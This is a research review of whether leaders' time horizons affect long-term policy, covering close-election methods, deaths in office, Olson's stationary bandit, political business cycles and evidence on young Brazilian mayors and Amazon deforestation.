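# Do leaders' personal time horizons shape how states govern long-term technology risks?

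## What a leader's time horizon is and how researchers test its effect

A leader's time horizon is how far into the future the leader looks when weighing a policy's consequences. Economists and political scientists study it because solving some public problems requires sacrifices now for benefits that come years later, often after the people who made the decision have left office or died. Climate change and pension shortfalls are the usual examples. Others are nuclear weapons and, more recently, advanced AI, because highly capable systems could cause very large harm through loss of control, misuse or conflict. Researchers ask whether a government does more about such problems when its leader is young, secure in power, or far from the next election.

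A long-term policy is one whose costs come early and whose benefits come mostly years later. Pandemic preparedness is a simple example. A government pays immediately to build disease laboratories, train their staff and stockpile protective equipment, but the benefit comes when there is an epidemic, which may be next winter or fifteen years from now under a different party. In a talk on political short-termism early in the coronavirus pandemic, the philosopher Tyler John partly blamed the severity of the outbreak on governments' failure to prepare in this way.

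### Life, office and legacy

The phrase "time horizon" covers several things that can vary independently. The lifespan horizon is the number of years a leader can expect to live, which researchers usually measure by age. The office horizon is the time a leader can expect to stay in power, which researchers measure by term limits, the electoral calendar or an estimate of the risk of removal. A leader may also have a legacy motive, which means caring about results that arrive after they leave office or die, for the sake of reputation, party or grandchildren. This motive is much harder to measure.

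Félix Houphouët-Boigny governed Côte d'Ivoire from 1960 until he died in 1993, in his eighties. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken 2005), a study of national leaders and economic growth, opens with his remark "There is only a number one: that's me". In his last years he had a very firm hold on office but little life left. A 38-year-old prime minister whose coalition is about to collapse is in the opposite position, with perhaps half a century to live and a few weeks to govern. The prime minister should be the one who builds laboratories if expected lifespan drives policy, and the autocrat should be if security in office does. The second prediction holds only up to a point, because a ruler without serious rivals leaves office mainly by dying, so a short remaining life also means a short remaining reign. A strong legacy motive could lead either of them to build.

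Most theory concerns how long leaders expect to stay in office. Wright (2008) argues in *To Invest or Insure?* that dictators have more reason to invest in public goods when they expect to last. Jacques similarly argues in *Electoral competition and the party politics of public investments* that democratic parties can look past voters' short-term priorities when they are likely to win the next election.

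Age is a less clear measure of a leader's time horizon. *Old and Young Politicians* (Alesina, Cassidy and Troiano, 2019), an article on Italian mayors, lists five ways in which young politicians may differ from old ones. They have longer to live with a policy's results and a longer career to protect, and they may also have more energy, different job prospects outside politics and different connections. Young politicians therefore have a reason to be patient, because they will live with the results for longer, but they can also have a reason to spend freely just before an election to protect their careers. When researchers find that young leaders behave differently, they still have to work out which of these differences explain it.

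### The arithmetic of leaving office

Suppose the laboratories cost c today and save b a year, on average, from year m onward. Suppose too that the leader counts only the benefits that arrive while still in office. Two things then shrink a future benefit. One is the discount factor d, a number below one by which a benefit loses weight for each year of delay. The other is p, the yearly chance of staying in office, because a leader who has gone collects nothing. A benefit in year t is worth b(dp)^t to this leader, and adding up all the years from m onward gives

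value in office = b(dp)^m / (1 − dp)

The leader builds if this exceeds c.

If c = 60, b = 10, m = 6 and d = 0.97, a leader with a 95 percent chance of staying in office each year values the laboratories at about 78 and builds them. A leader with a 75 percent chance values them at about 5.4 and does not build them. The two leaders are equally patient and the laboratories are the same, but the secure leader has a 74 percent chance of still being in office in year six, while the insecure one has an 18 percent chance. The benefits over all future years, regardless of who is in power, come to about 278.

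But if the first benefits arrive in year ten instead of year six, even the secure leader's valuation drops to about 56, and the leader does not build the laboratories.

A modest legacy motive can have the same effect on a leader's decision as a long tenure. If benefits after departure get a weight w, where zero means the leader ignores them and one means they count in full, the insecure leader's valuation becomes 5.4 + 272w, which passes 60 once w is above about 0.20. Even a leader who is certain to be out within the year would build at a weight of about 0.22. Explaining policy by job security alone therefore requires assuming that leaders care very little about what happens after they leave office.

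In the same formula, if a leader counts every benefit that arrives within his or her lifetime, in office or out, p becomes the yearly chance of staying alive. At 98 percent, the laboratories are worth about 149. By this calculation, most leaders who refuse to build them do so because they might lose office, not because they might die.

The formula treats p as fixed, which is an obvious weakness. In practice, an expensive policy with no visible result may lose the leader votes. If building the laboratories lowers the yearly chance of survival in office from 95 to 90 percent, their value to the secure leader falls to about 35, well below their price. A politician with a long career ahead has more to lose in this way, which can make them more short-sighted, as Alesina and colleagues suspected.

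### Comparing leaders who did not arrive by chance

Simple comparisons of young and old leaders, or of secure and insecure ones, reveal little about the effect of time horizons, because leaders do not come to power at random. Olken gives the standard example in a set of lecture slides, *Leaders*. American presidents are more likely to lose when the economy is doing badly, so anyone who compares growth before and after a change of president will confuse the effect of the new president with that of the slump that removed the old one. Comparisons based on job security have the same problem. Jones and Olken cite evidence that high growth inhibits coups, so a dictator may be secure because the country is prospering, and not the other way round.

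One remedy is to follow the same place over time. Alesina and colleagues collected data on about 23,000 mayoral terms in Italian towns and compared terms under older and younger mayors within each town. This removes the influence of anything constant about the town, such as its geography or a lasting preference for young politicians. They also adjusted for election years that were unusual everywhere. But changes within a town can still mislead. If voters turn against debt and choose an older mayor in the same year, the effect of their change of mind will look like an effect of the mayor's age. They therefore repeated the analysis on terms that followed elections with a margin of five percentage points or less, where chance had more to do with who won.

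Term limits give the most precise measure of the office horizon because the law fixes the date of departure. *Fiscal Deficits and Executive Planning Horizons*, by Seiferling, uses data from 79 countries between 1980 and 2012 to compare governments that know they will be out of office with governments that face an uncertain election. But a term limit also frees leaders from having to please voters, because they cannot stand again for the same office. The short horizon should reduce long-term investment, while the freedom from voters may increase it, and researchers observe only the net result. Term-limited leaders have also usually won an extra election, so they are more experienced than the first-term leaders they are compared with.

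Alesina and colleagues looked separately at mayors who could run again and mayors who could not, since a binding term limit rules out the next term without shortening the mayor's life. If young mayors behave differently from older ones only when they can run again, the reason is more likely to be their careers than how long they have left to live. The test doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because a young mayor at the end of a last term may be aiming for the provincial government.

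Deaths in office come closest to a natural experiment on national leaders. Jones and Olken collected data on 1,108 leaders in 130 countries since 1945, of whom 105 died in office. They excluded the 28 who were assassinated, since a murder may itself reflect turmoil in the country, and had usable economic growth data around 57 of the deaths from illness or accident. They compared average growth in the years before and after each death, and found that the changes were large relative to the country's ordinary swings in autocracies but not in democracies. The result matters here because leaders' time horizons can hardly shape policy if leaders themselves do not. But it concerns growth, and it does not show which quality of a leader made the difference. A null result would also have been hard to interpret, because if each leader closely resembles the last, nothing changes at a death even where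 leaders have great power.

Researchers can also ask politicians directly. As part of a survey over several years, Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas gave more than 1,500 elected politicians a decision task with a trade-off between the short and the long term (*Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*). This shows how politicians choose when the researcher controls the options, which records of actual decisions cannot do. But politicians don't lose votes for choosing the long-term option in a survey, as they might in office.

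### What a close election can isolate

Much of the evidence on leaders' traits comes from close-election designs, which compare places where one type of candidate barely won with places where that type barely lost. *Young Politicians and Long-Term Policy* (Dahis, de las Heras and Saavedra, 2023) uses this design to study how young mayors affect deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon. Candidates counted as young if they were among the youngest fifth of candidates in the country that year. The young mayors were on average 17.8 years younger than their rivals.

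The logic is that near-ties are close to coin tosses, so the two groups of places should otherwise be alike. Critics have disputed this, pointing out that the incumbent's party wins very close races suspiciously often. *On The Validity Of The Regression Discontinuity Design For Estimating Electoral Effects* (Eggers, Folke and colleagues, 2013) examined the dispute using data on more than 40,000 close races. Marshall (2022), in *Can Close Election Regression Discontinuity Designs Identify Effects of Winning Politician Characteristics?*, cites this work, which covers ten countries, as support for treating such results as chance. He raises a different objection that is more damaging for the study of time horizons.

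The coin toss decides which candidate wins, but it does not assign age at random, and young and old candidates differ in many other ways. In the Brazilian sample, 43 percent of the young mayors had gone to college, against 27 percent of the others. Dahis and colleagues adjust for education and several other traits, but they say their estimate still reflects a combination of characteristics, not youth alone.

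Marshall adds that comparing the winners of close races makes this problem worse. Suppose voters' bias against youth lowers a young candidate's vote margin by four points. A young candidate who ties with an older one must have made up those points through greater competence or luck. If competence and luck vary equally, each makes up two points on average. Young winners of close races will therefore be more competent than the older winners they are compared with, even if young and old candidates in general are equally competent. Any benefit of that extra competence will look like an effect of youth.

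In his simplest model, the estimate settles, as the data grow, at

τ − γαβs / (1 + β²s)

where τ is the true effect of the trait, α is the votes the trait wins (negative if it loses them), β is the votes that competence wins, γ is the effect of competence on the outcome, and s is the variation in competence relative to the variation in luck. The error vanishes if voters do not care about the trait, or if competence has no bearing on the outcome. Neither is easy to believe of age and public policy. Marshall found that 118 of 126 published studies of this type did not so much as mention the problem. Nor is it reassuring when young and old winners look alike on paper. Marshall (2024), in a summary of the article, points out that if a trait moves votes and the race was close anyway, something must have offset it, and a researcher who cannot see the difference should suspect one that the data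 do not record.

Bertoli and Hazlett (2025), in *Seeing Like a District*, accept the mathematics but draw a different conclusion. They explain that a close-election design can estimate the average difference between what happens in a district if its younger candidate narrowly wins and what happens if its older candidate does. It cannot estimate the difference between what a given leader does and what the same leader would have done at another age. They found that 17 of 28 recent articles in leading journals shifted between these two quantities. In their view, the district-level quantity is usually the one worth estimating, because voters and parties choose among whole people and cannot change a single trait of a candidate.

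That defence is fair if the question is whether to elect younger leaders. It helps less with time horizons, because researchers need to know whether expected years of life or office cause the effect, rather than schooling or competence. They can start with close elections but need to add something else, such as a check on whether the effect is larger where horizons differ more.

Age poses a further complication because it is continuous, and researchers have to split it into two categories. Bertoli and Hazlett describe a study of war, by Bertoli and two other colleagues, that labels each candidate as older or younger than the main opponent and keeps only races with an age gap of at least ten years. A "younger" leader in one country may therefore be older than the "older" leader in another.

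### Age or generation

Even a clear difference between young and old leaders may have nothing to do with how long they expect to live. It could be a cohort effect, which comes from being born and schooled in a certain period, rather than an age effect, which comes from being a certain age. A mayor who was 35 in 2012, for example, was born around 1977 and could not have gone to school in the 1950s. Bell (2020) warns in *Age period cohort analysis* that, because age is always the current year minus the year of birth, nobody can estimate the linear part of these effects without strong assumptions about at least one of them. He argues that researchers who think they have found a way around this are making assumptions without noticing.

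If young mayors protect forests because they have decades left to live in the resulting climate, their concern should fade as they age, and every generation of young politicians should share it. If they protect forests because they learned about climate change at school, they may well continue to do so at 70.

Dahis and colleagues reason that if remaining years of life are what counts, a 50-year-old who beats a 60-year-old should make about as much difference as a 30-year-old who beats a 40-year-old. They find no clear effect when they compare younger with older winners across the whole age range, and conclude that generation matters more than age. The test is reasonable but rather blunt. Ten years is a much larger share of the life remaining at 70 than at 30, so the lifespan horizon should matter most in contests between older candidates, and an average over all ages could hide that effect.

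### Too few leaders

The last difficulty is the small number of cases. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, describes this problem in the blog post *No, I don't believe that claim based on regression discontinuity analysis that . . .*, which examines a published finding that narrowly winning an election for governor adds five to ten years to an American politician's life. Taken literally, the result meant that candidates who barely lost could expect to live about 25 more years, those who barely won 35, and those who won or lost by five points 30. Gelman reanalyzed the data with 311 candidates and an ordinary regression, and estimated an effect of 2.4 years with a standard error of 2.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When he kept only the 153 candidates within five points of a tie, the estimate rose to 7.5 years. When he also stopped adjusting for the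 candidate's age, even though age matters for predicting remaining life, it rose to almost 12.

He argues more broadly that such a study could not have measured a small effect accurately. With a standard error of 2.4 years, an estimate has to reach nearly five years to be statistically significant. If the true effect is one year, the estimate will either be statistically insignificant or about five times too large, and journals prefer to publish the exaggerated estimates.

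In *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design*, Stommes, Aronow and Sävje (2021) found signs of this in 45 political science studies from three leading journals. Close to the conventional threshold for significance, 14 main results fell just above it and 5 just below, whereas chance alone would produce a roughly even split. Among the analyses that used election data, only 13 percent had the usual 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which many researchers would consider large enough to matter. For an effect of 0.5, which is large for the field, the share was 46 percent.

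National leaders provide the fewest cases to study. Jones and Olken found 57 usable deaths of leaders in half a century of world history, and Stommes and colleagues estimate that there have been about 200 contemporary elections for American governor, most of them not close. Mayoral elections number in the thousands, which is why so much of the better evidence concerns towns. But mayors do not command nuclear arsenals or sign treaties on AI, so that evidence does not test such decisions directly.

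## Four explanations of why governments act, or fail to act, for the long term

A government may not build disease laboratories because its leader expects to be gone before they are useful, because voters would rather have the money now, because the leader doubts that an epidemic is coming, or because the health ministry could not run them. Researchers have turned each of these reasons into a general explanation of why governments neglect the future. The explanations overlap, and few scholars rely on one alone, but they lead to different predictions about whether a younger or more secure leader would do any better.

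### Rulers who expect to stay

The best-known argument that long rule encourages investment is the economist Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). He begins with China in the 1920s, when warlords held much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his subjects heavily year after year, yet most apparently preferred him to White Wolf, a bandit who robbed people and moved on.

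In Olson's explanation, a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind. People who expect to be robbed produce little, so there is soon little to steal. A "stationary bandit", who holds a territory and keeps other thieves out, collects more in the long run by taking only part of what people earn, because they then have a reason to plant and save. He also gains by spending on public goods such as roads and public order. If he takes a third of national income in taxes, he gains by spending until the last dollar adds only three dollars to national income, because one of the three comes back to him. His subjects would be better off if he spent more, but they are much better off than under anarchy.

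All this depends on the ruler expecting to stay in power. A ruler who cares only about the coming year gains by seizing any property worth more than the tax it will yield that year, and by defaulting on debts and printing money. Suppose a workshop is worth 100 and pays 8 a year in tax, starting now. Under the formula used earlier for the laboratories, with the same discount factor of 0.97, a ruler with a 95 percent chance of surviving each year values the taxes at about 102, more than the workshop is worth, so he leaves it alone, while a ruler with a 75 percent chance values them at about 29 and seizes it.

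Olson finds support in the old wish "long live the king", which subjects had good reason to mean. He also suggests two reasons why so many societies accepted hereditary rule, although a king's son is very unlikely to be the best person for the job. A king who cares about his heir's reign plans beyond his own, and a known heir makes a fight over the succession less likely. Caring about an heir's reign is a legacy motive, so even Olson's ruler looks past his expected time in office.

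The political scientist Margaret Levi applied similar reasoning to taxation in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988). She argues that rulers maximize revenue within limits set by their bargaining power, the cost of collecting taxes and their discount rates. A ruler's discount rate rises (equivalently, the discount factor falls) when the ruler's future becomes uncertain. Insecure rulers should therefore extract more from their subjects now, even if this reduces later revenue.

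Her main example is Rome. Under the late Republic, the state auctioned the right to collect taxes to private contractors, who paid in advance and had every reason to extract as much as they could. The practice declined after Augustus ended the civil wars and established the rule of the emperors. Monson (2007), in *Rule and Revenue in Egypt and Rome*, illustrates what insecurity had meant for taxpayers. Cassius and Brutus supposedly took ten years of taxes from the province of Asia in one year, and Mark Antony later took another nine years' worth.

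Monson then tests Levi's argument on Egypt, where papyri and inscribed potsherds preserve unusually good tax records. Egypt was a separate kingdom until 30 BC, and in its last two centuries it had a major revolt or civil war at least once a generation. He concludes that the tax burden fell once Roman rule brought stability. This fits Levi's argument, but it is one more case from the same empire. The emperors also changed the administration, introducing regular censuses in the provinces. Heavy taxes may also have provoked the revolts. Monson accepts that poverty contributed to them but thinks that insecurity caused heavy taxes more than the reverse.

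Olson also assumes that a secure ruler wants revenue. In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that Stalin and Mao may have wanted personal power, or something stranger. He adds that a ruler who could lose a whole country may resist reform more fiercely, for fear that richer and freer subjects will overthrow him.

Robinson (2001), in *When is a State Predatory?*, builds a model around this fear. A ruling group decides how much to spend on infrastructure, which raises output but also makes it easier for rivals to take power. In simplified form, the group keeps spending until

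s × (extra output) = 1 + d × (extra risk of losing power) × (value of being in power rather than out)

where s is the group's share of output and d is its discount factor. The left side is what the rulers receive from one more dollar of infrastructure, and the right side is the dollar itself plus what they risk by spending it. More patient rulers attach more value to their future years in power, so the right side is larger for them and they build less. Suppose a road costs the rulers 10, brings them 12 and raises their chance of losing power by three percentage points. If losing power would cost them 50, the expected loss is 1.5 and they build the road. If they are more patient and put the cost at 100, the expected loss is 3 and they don't.

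Robinson's model leaves out most of what makes patience useful, because its infrastructure lasts for only one period and patient rulers get none of the later benefits on which Olson relies. If roads lasted for decades, patience would increase both the benefit and the danger of building them, and either could be greater. Robinson expects rulers to underinvest mainly where power is lucrative, natural resources are plentiful, education is scarce and politics is unstable. But the fear of losing power can also lead a ruler to tax more lightly, as Grossman and Noh (1990) show in *A Theory of Kleptocracy with Probabilistic Survival and Reputation*. How a ruler governs therefore depends largely on whether good policy strengthens the ruler or the ruler's rivals.

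The lifespan version of the argument replaces years in office with years of life. A 40-year-old leader deciding about sea walls for the 2060s may well live to rely on them, while a 75-year-old almost certainly won't. As John points out in his talk on short-termism, none of us will ever meet people who live at a different time, so favoring friends and family means favoring the present. Younger leaders' friends will generally live longer, so affection should add to the effect of self-interest. Older leaders may have grandchildren, however, and John describes research on whether elderly people make a society more short-sighted as "a mess". He thinks any effect is probably small. That research also concerns old people in general, and elderly leaders are an unusual group.

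### Politicians who need votes

In a democracy, a leader's patience may have little effect on policy if voters are impatient. The economist Anthony Downs, whose work in the 1950s shaped this view, argued that "parties formulate policies in order to win elections" and not the other way round. In this view, a government neglects the future when voters reward it for doing so, and its behavior depends on when the next election is.

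William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, put the idea into a formal model in 1975. He assumed that voters judge a government by the recent past and that governments can buy lower unemployment for a while at the price of higher inflation. Dubois (2016), in *Political Business Cycles 40 Years after Nordhaus*, gives a simplified version with two periods and an election at the end of the second. Output rises above normal only when inflation is higher than people expected:

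output = normal output + γ × (inflation − expected inflation)

People expect inflation to stay where it was in the previous period. Voters dislike inflation, with strength m, and they dislike output below a target that lies α above normal, with strength l. By election day they have partly forgotten the first period, so it counts for only 1/(1 + ρ) as much as the second. The government that loses the fewest votes will change inflation by

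- α/γ − (2 + ρ)m / (2lγ²) early in the term
- α/γ − m / (2lγ²) before the election

Let γ and l be 1, m and α be 2, and ρ be 1, so that the first period counts half as much as the second. In the first period, the government cuts inflation by one point, which pushes output one point below normal. Before the election, it raises inflation by one point, which pushes output one point above normal. Inflation ends where it started, but voters remember the boom better than the slump.

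If voters forget nothing, ρ is zero and the early slump disappears in this example. The boom remains, because it raises expected inflation after the election, and the government ignores what happens then. To remove the boom too, voters would also have to look ahead.

In *Alternative Approaches to the Political Business Cycle* (1989), Nordhaus uses this kind of model to predict that governments will fight inflation early in a term and stimulate the economy as the election approaches. He also predicts that, because voters look backward, the political system as a whole will have a short time horizon and settle at high inflation. The first prediction leaves some room for long-term policy, since a government can impose a cost just after an election and hope that voters forget. Such a system may favor a bridge that opens before the next vote, but it gives governments no good time to start one that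 takes fifteen years to build.

The argument does not require voters to be short-sighted about everything, though. In John List and Daniel Sturm's model of environmental policy, for example, politicians court voters who care mainly about the environment. MacKenzie (2013) goes further and argues that democracy can encourage longer-term thinking. He disputes the common view that short electoral cycles and voters' immediate concerns prevent democracies from dealing with long-term problems.

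Economists soon attacked the assumption that governments can fool the same voters repeatedly. If voters understand why a boom arrives just before an election, they will discount it, so the government has no reason to create one. Kenneth Rogoff and Anne Sibert kept part of the theory by assuming that voters are rational but learn how competent a government is only after a delay. A government can then use its budget before an election to look more competent than it is.

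Douglas Hibbs proposed another rival theory, in which parties have policy preferences of their own. The left accepts more inflation to reduce unemployment, and the right accepts more unemployment to reduce inflation. Policy then changes when a new party takes over, and much less as an election approaches. Nordhaus himself came to think that parties want both to hold office and to achieve results. He wrote that saying politicians care only about being elected is like saying lawyers care only about winning lawsuits, when most criminal cases end with the defense accepting a plea bargain.

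Dubois lists seven early studies that found Nordhaus's cycle in inflation or unemployment and seven that did not. The clearest example is Richard Nixon's first term as American president. According to *Historical Political Business Cycles in the United States*, his government restrained the economy for two years before the run-up to the 1972 election. The theory applies to every politician who wants another term, so it should have more than one very good example. Nordhaus expected such difficulties because countries have different institutions and voters can learn to recognize the trick.

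### What leaders learned and lived through

Other researchers think that leaders do what they believe is right, and that their beliefs come mostly from what they learned and lived through before taking office. On this view, any difference between young and old leaders is a cohort effect. For example, a politician who grew up during a famine may fill granaries at both 45 and 75, whether or not they have a safe majority.

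China's history supports this view. Mao Zedong ruled for almost 27 years, but someone who treated the country as a long-term source of revenue would hardly have chosen his policies. He forced peasants into collective farms and later launched the Cultural Revolution. Jones and Olken report that growth averaged 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent afterwards. Deng Xiaoping, who turned the country toward markets, was in his seventies when he came to power in 1978, so his remaining lifespan alone gave him little reason to start a program whose benefits would take decades to arrive.

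Mozambique changed direction even more abruptly after its leader died. Samora Machel, a former guerrilla leader, became president in 1975, nationalized private land and set up a one-party communist state. The economy shrank by an average of 7.7 percent a year until he died in a plane crash in 1986. His successor, Joaquim Chissano, came from the same movement but adopted free-market policies, allowed rival parties and made peace with the rebels. Growth averaged 2.4 percent a year from Machel's death until Jones and Olken wrote. Policy changed while the same party stayed in power, which suggests that the leader mattered. But communist governments elsewhere were also losing confidence and Soviet support in the late 1980s, so Machel might have changed course too.

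Beliefs may matter even where politicians share goals. Nordhaus reports a comment by the economist Charles Schultze, who suggested that parties work with different "models" of how the economy operates. Two finance ministers could both want low unemployment in ten years and still disagree about whether a deficit today would help. Researchers have made a similar argument about security policy, linking leaders' past experience as rebels to their pursuit of nuclear weapons.

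This explanation can fit almost any decision, because a biographer can usually find a belief or a childhood event to account for it afterward. Schultze also observed that a party's model of the world tends to suit the policies it already prefers, so a belief may be an excuse for a decision rather than its cause. To test the explanation fairly, researchers must use experiences recorded before the leader took office and state in advance which policies those experiences should produce.

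### Parties, agencies and rules

All three explanations so far concern the leader or the voters the leader must please. Many scholars doubt that leaders matter much. Jones and Olken trace this doubt to Tolstoy, who thought that famous leaders merely lent their names to events beyond anyone's control, and to Marx, who thought that leaders choose from options that history has already fixed. Economists who studied growth tended to agree. Jones said in an interview that these economists would have allowed leaders some influence but "assumed that they wouldn't have much effect".

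The modern version is less sweeping than Tolstoy's. A president who wants to build disease laboratories needs money from the legislature, and often the consent of coalition partners or a second chamber. Political scientists call anyone who can block a change a "veto player", and the more veto players there are, the less one leader can do. The president also needs a civil service that can choose sites and hire virologists. Once the laboratories exist, a budget rule or a strong agency may keep them open under a successor who would not have built them.

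John treats institutions as a separate problem from ignorance and lack of motivation, because they can stop politicians who know what to do for the long term and want to do it. In one of his examples, a leader creates a body to protect future generations and the next leader abolishes it. In the 1990s, the US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised on technology and other matters of long-term importance. Alan Jacobs, a political scientist who studies long-term policies as investments, also argues that institutions play a large part in whether governments make those investments.

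Olson's account of democracies also relies on institutions. He concedes that democratic leaders may have even shorter horizons than the typical autocrat, and that this makes democracies a good deal less efficient. But a country can have a longer time horizon than any of its leaders. People in secure democracies set up trusts for their great-grandchildren because they expect the courts to enforce property rights long after the present government has gone. Autocrats can promise the same protection, but no judge can hold them to it. In Olson's view, this is why good economic performance rarely outlasts one or two dictators.

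The institutional explanation is sometimes compatible with the one about leaders' horizons. In *Weak States And Steady States* (2016), a theoretical study of how states develop the ability to raise taxes, politics can interfere with that development through a lack of checks and balances or through frequent turnover, which makes governments short-sighted. Turnover shortens the horizon of whoever is in office, so a political system can produce short-sighted leaders one after another, whatever their age or character.

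The origin of good institutions also needs explaining. Somebody has to create the agency or pass the budget rule, and usually gives something up to benefit later governments. That is itself a long-term policy, and the people who adopt it need a motive.

### Whether it matters who leads

The explanations based on horizons and beliefs both assume that individual leaders matter. Jones and Olken tested this assumption by studying deaths in office. They measured growth over the five years before and the five years after each of the 57 deaths, leaving out the year of the death.

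Growth would differ between the two periods even if leaders were irrelevant. In the countries concerned, yearly growth had a standard deviation of about six percentage points. If each year's fluctuation were independent, the change from one five-year average to the next would have a standard deviation of about 3.8 points, which is enough to hide the effect of almost any single leader. Jones and Olken therefore looked at all the deaths together. For each one, they squared the change in growth and divided it by the squared change that ordinary fluctuations would produce on average:

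J = average of (growth after − growth before)² / (2σ²/T)

Here σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth in the country and T is the number of years in each period. If leaders are irrelevant, J should be close to 1.

The statistic was 1.31, and a value that high would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. A second test, which ranked the change at each death against changes in the same country in other years, gave a probability of just under 2 percent. When Jones and Olken pretended that the deaths had happened five or six years earlier, they found nothing unusual, and growth did not predict when leaders would die. They estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year, so a decade under such a leader would leave a country roughly 15 percent richer than a decade under an average one.

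Autocrats account for most of this effect. J was 1.62 for the 29 autocrats, which implies an effect of 2.1 points a year, and 1.00 for the 22 democratic leaders. Among the autocrats, growth changed markedly after the deaths of nine who ruled without political parties, but not detectably after the deaths of fifteen who ruled with them. Jones and Olken conclude that leaders matter where institutions are weak, a position they associate with the sociologist Max Weber.

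An autocrat without a legislature can collectivize farming by decree, while a prime minister would first have to persuade a cabinet and a parliament. Democracies also choose leaders differently and can remove bad ones more easily. Voters and parties may reject unusual candidates, so that each leader resembles the last, and they may dismiss a disastrous leader before the damage shows up in five years of growth figures. Jones and Olken say they cannot cleanly separate these explanations.

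The result for democracies rests on 22 deaths, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Under two other classifications of political systems, the ranking test found some effect of democratic leaders, though it disappeared when the comparison began a year or more later. Even if democratic leaders have no effect, institutions may not be what constrains them. If every politician competes for the same voters, as Downs supposed, a dead leader's successor will adopt much the same policies even where the law allows different ones.

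The study also provides a small test of time horizons. Neither a leader's age nor years in office predicted whether growth would rise or fall after the leader's death. If old rulers neglect the future, growth should tend to improve when the oldest of them die. On average, growth barely changed, and some countries did better after a death while others did worse, as one would expect if the effect depended on who the leader was.

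This test deserves little weight, however. Leaders who died in office were eight years older than the typical leader, so there are fewer young leaders to compare. The number of years a leader has served is also a poor guide to how many more are expected. In addition, a laboratory or a pension reform may not raise growth within five years.

Jones and Olken also examined particular policies as well as growth. They found that inflation changed after the deaths of autocrats, but found no persuasive evidence of changes in government spending, trade or armed conflict. For most of the deaths, they lacked adequate data on taxes or public debt. Their study therefore gives good reason to think that some leaders matter, but it provides little evidence about long-term investment.

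### Where the explanations part

The four explanations are easiest to tell apart when one circumstance changes and the others stay the same. The table gives the simplest prediction of each.

| What changes | Horizons | Elections | Beliefs | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ruler becomes safer from a coup | More investment | No change | No change | No change |
| A term limit bars the leader from standing again | Less investment | The leader stops courting voters | No change | Little change |
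| The same leader grows old in office | Less investment, in the lifespan version | No change | No change | No change |
| A successor of the same age and party has a different past | No change | No change | Policy changes | Little change |
| A strong agency takes over the decision | Little change | Little change | Little change | Policy changes |

If expected time in office shapes policy, a leader's policy should change when only that expectation changes. Finding that secure rulers invest no more than insecure ones in otherwise similar countries would seriously weaken this explanation. Its defenders could appeal to a legacy motive, but they would then be conceding that tenure matters much less than they claimed, since even a modest legacy motive made up for a short tenure in the laboratory example. The lifespan version would fail if leaders of the same generation made the same choices at 45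 and at 70.

The timing of policy is a better test of the electoral explanation. It would count against Nordhaus if governments imposed costs as readily in the year before an election as in the year after, or if leaders behaved the same way whether or not they could run again. If long-term policy does follow the electoral calendar, the cause could be the need for votes or a shorter office horizon, because an approaching election also brings the leader's possible departure closer. Comparing close races with safe ones does not fully separate these causes, since a safe seat both lengthens the horizon and reduces the need to please voters. Term limits are more useful because they shorten the horizon while removing the need for votes.

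If beliefs shape how leaders govern for the long term, leaders with different pasts should act differently even when they are alike in age, party and security in office. Beliefs would not easily explain why a leader drops a long-held policy as soon as the polls turn, or takes up a policy only after winning a safe majority.

The deaths of autocrats already count against the strongest form of the institutional explanation. It has held up better in democracies. The strongest evidence against it there would be a series of cases in which a new leader took over after a sudden death or a very close party leadership contest and reversed a costly long-term program, even though the party, civil service and budget rules stayed the same. Mozambique in 1986 looks somewhat similar, but it was a one-party state.

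## Whether younger leaders do more for the long term

Deforestation is a good test of whether young politicians look further ahead, because clearing jungle creates pasture almost at once, while the carbon from the trees stays in the atmosphere for decades. A mayor who discourages clearing therefore gives up local income now for a benefit that mostly comes later. If expected lifespan drives policy, forests should shrink more slowly under young mayors than under older ones. Dahis and colleagues found a large difference in this direction in the Brazilian Amazon.

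### Young mayors in the Amazon

The region has 772 municipalities, which cover about half of Brazil. Mayors serve four-year terms and can win re-election once. The federal government does most of the policing of illegal clearing, but a mayor can build roads, support farmers or ignore illegal clearing. Some may have reasons to ignore it, since 118 mayoral candidates were on the federal environmental agency's watch list for offenses such as illegal clearing and burning.

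Dahis and colleagues measured forest clearing from satellite images, which mayors cannot falsify. They studied mayoral elections between 2004 and 2016 in which the top two candidates were one from the youngest fifth, up to about 35 years old, and one who was older, separated by fewer than ten percentage points. The young candidate won 79 of these 169 elections.

Municipalities that elected the older candidate lost an average of 0.76 percent of the forest they had in 2000 each year. Electing the young candidate lowered that loss by 0.56 percentage points, or 74 percent. In a municipality with 4,500 square kilometers of forest, roughly the Amazon average, that would save about 25 square kilometers a year. Local income per person did not fall measurably, although farming's share of the economy shrank by nearly seven percentage points.

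The table shows this estimate and three others from the same study. Each is the change in yearly forest loss, in percentage points, with its standard error in parentheses. The adjusted estimates control for the mayor's education, sex, party, marital status and whether the mayor is in a second term.

| Who won, and against whom | Average age gap | Unadjusted | Adjusted | Observations (adjusted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
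| Youngest fifth, against anyone older | 18 years | −0.48 (0.20) | −0.56 (0.19) | 637 |
| Youngest fifth, against oldest fifth | 27 years | −0.95 (0.40) | −0.34 (0.32) | 169 |
| Oldest fifth, against anyone younger | 17 years | 0.07 (0.14) | 0.10 (0.15) | 1,637 |
| The younger of any two candidates | 11 years | 0.02 (0.09) | 0.03 (0.10) | 3,766 |

If younger mayors protect forests because of their age, the effect should be largest in elections between the youngest and oldest candidates. It is largest there before adjustment, but adjusting for the mayors' other traits removes almost two thirds of it, and the rest is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The comparison uses only 44 elections, so it can't rule out a large effect.

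The main estimate is also less certain than its standard error suggests. Each of the 637 observations covers one year of a mayor's term, and Dahis and colleagues treat the three or four years of a term as separate evidence. But a mayor who tolerates clearing in one year will probably tolerate it in the next. If half of the unexplained variation in forest loss lasted for a whole term, the standard error would be about 0.29 instead of 0.19, and the result would fall just short of conventional significance.

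Gelman's warning about small studies applies here too. Even with the published standard error, an estimate has to reach about 0.37 points, half the normal amount of clearing, to be statistically significant. Cutting deforestation by a fifth would be a remarkable success for a young mayor, but this study would probably have missed an effect of that size.

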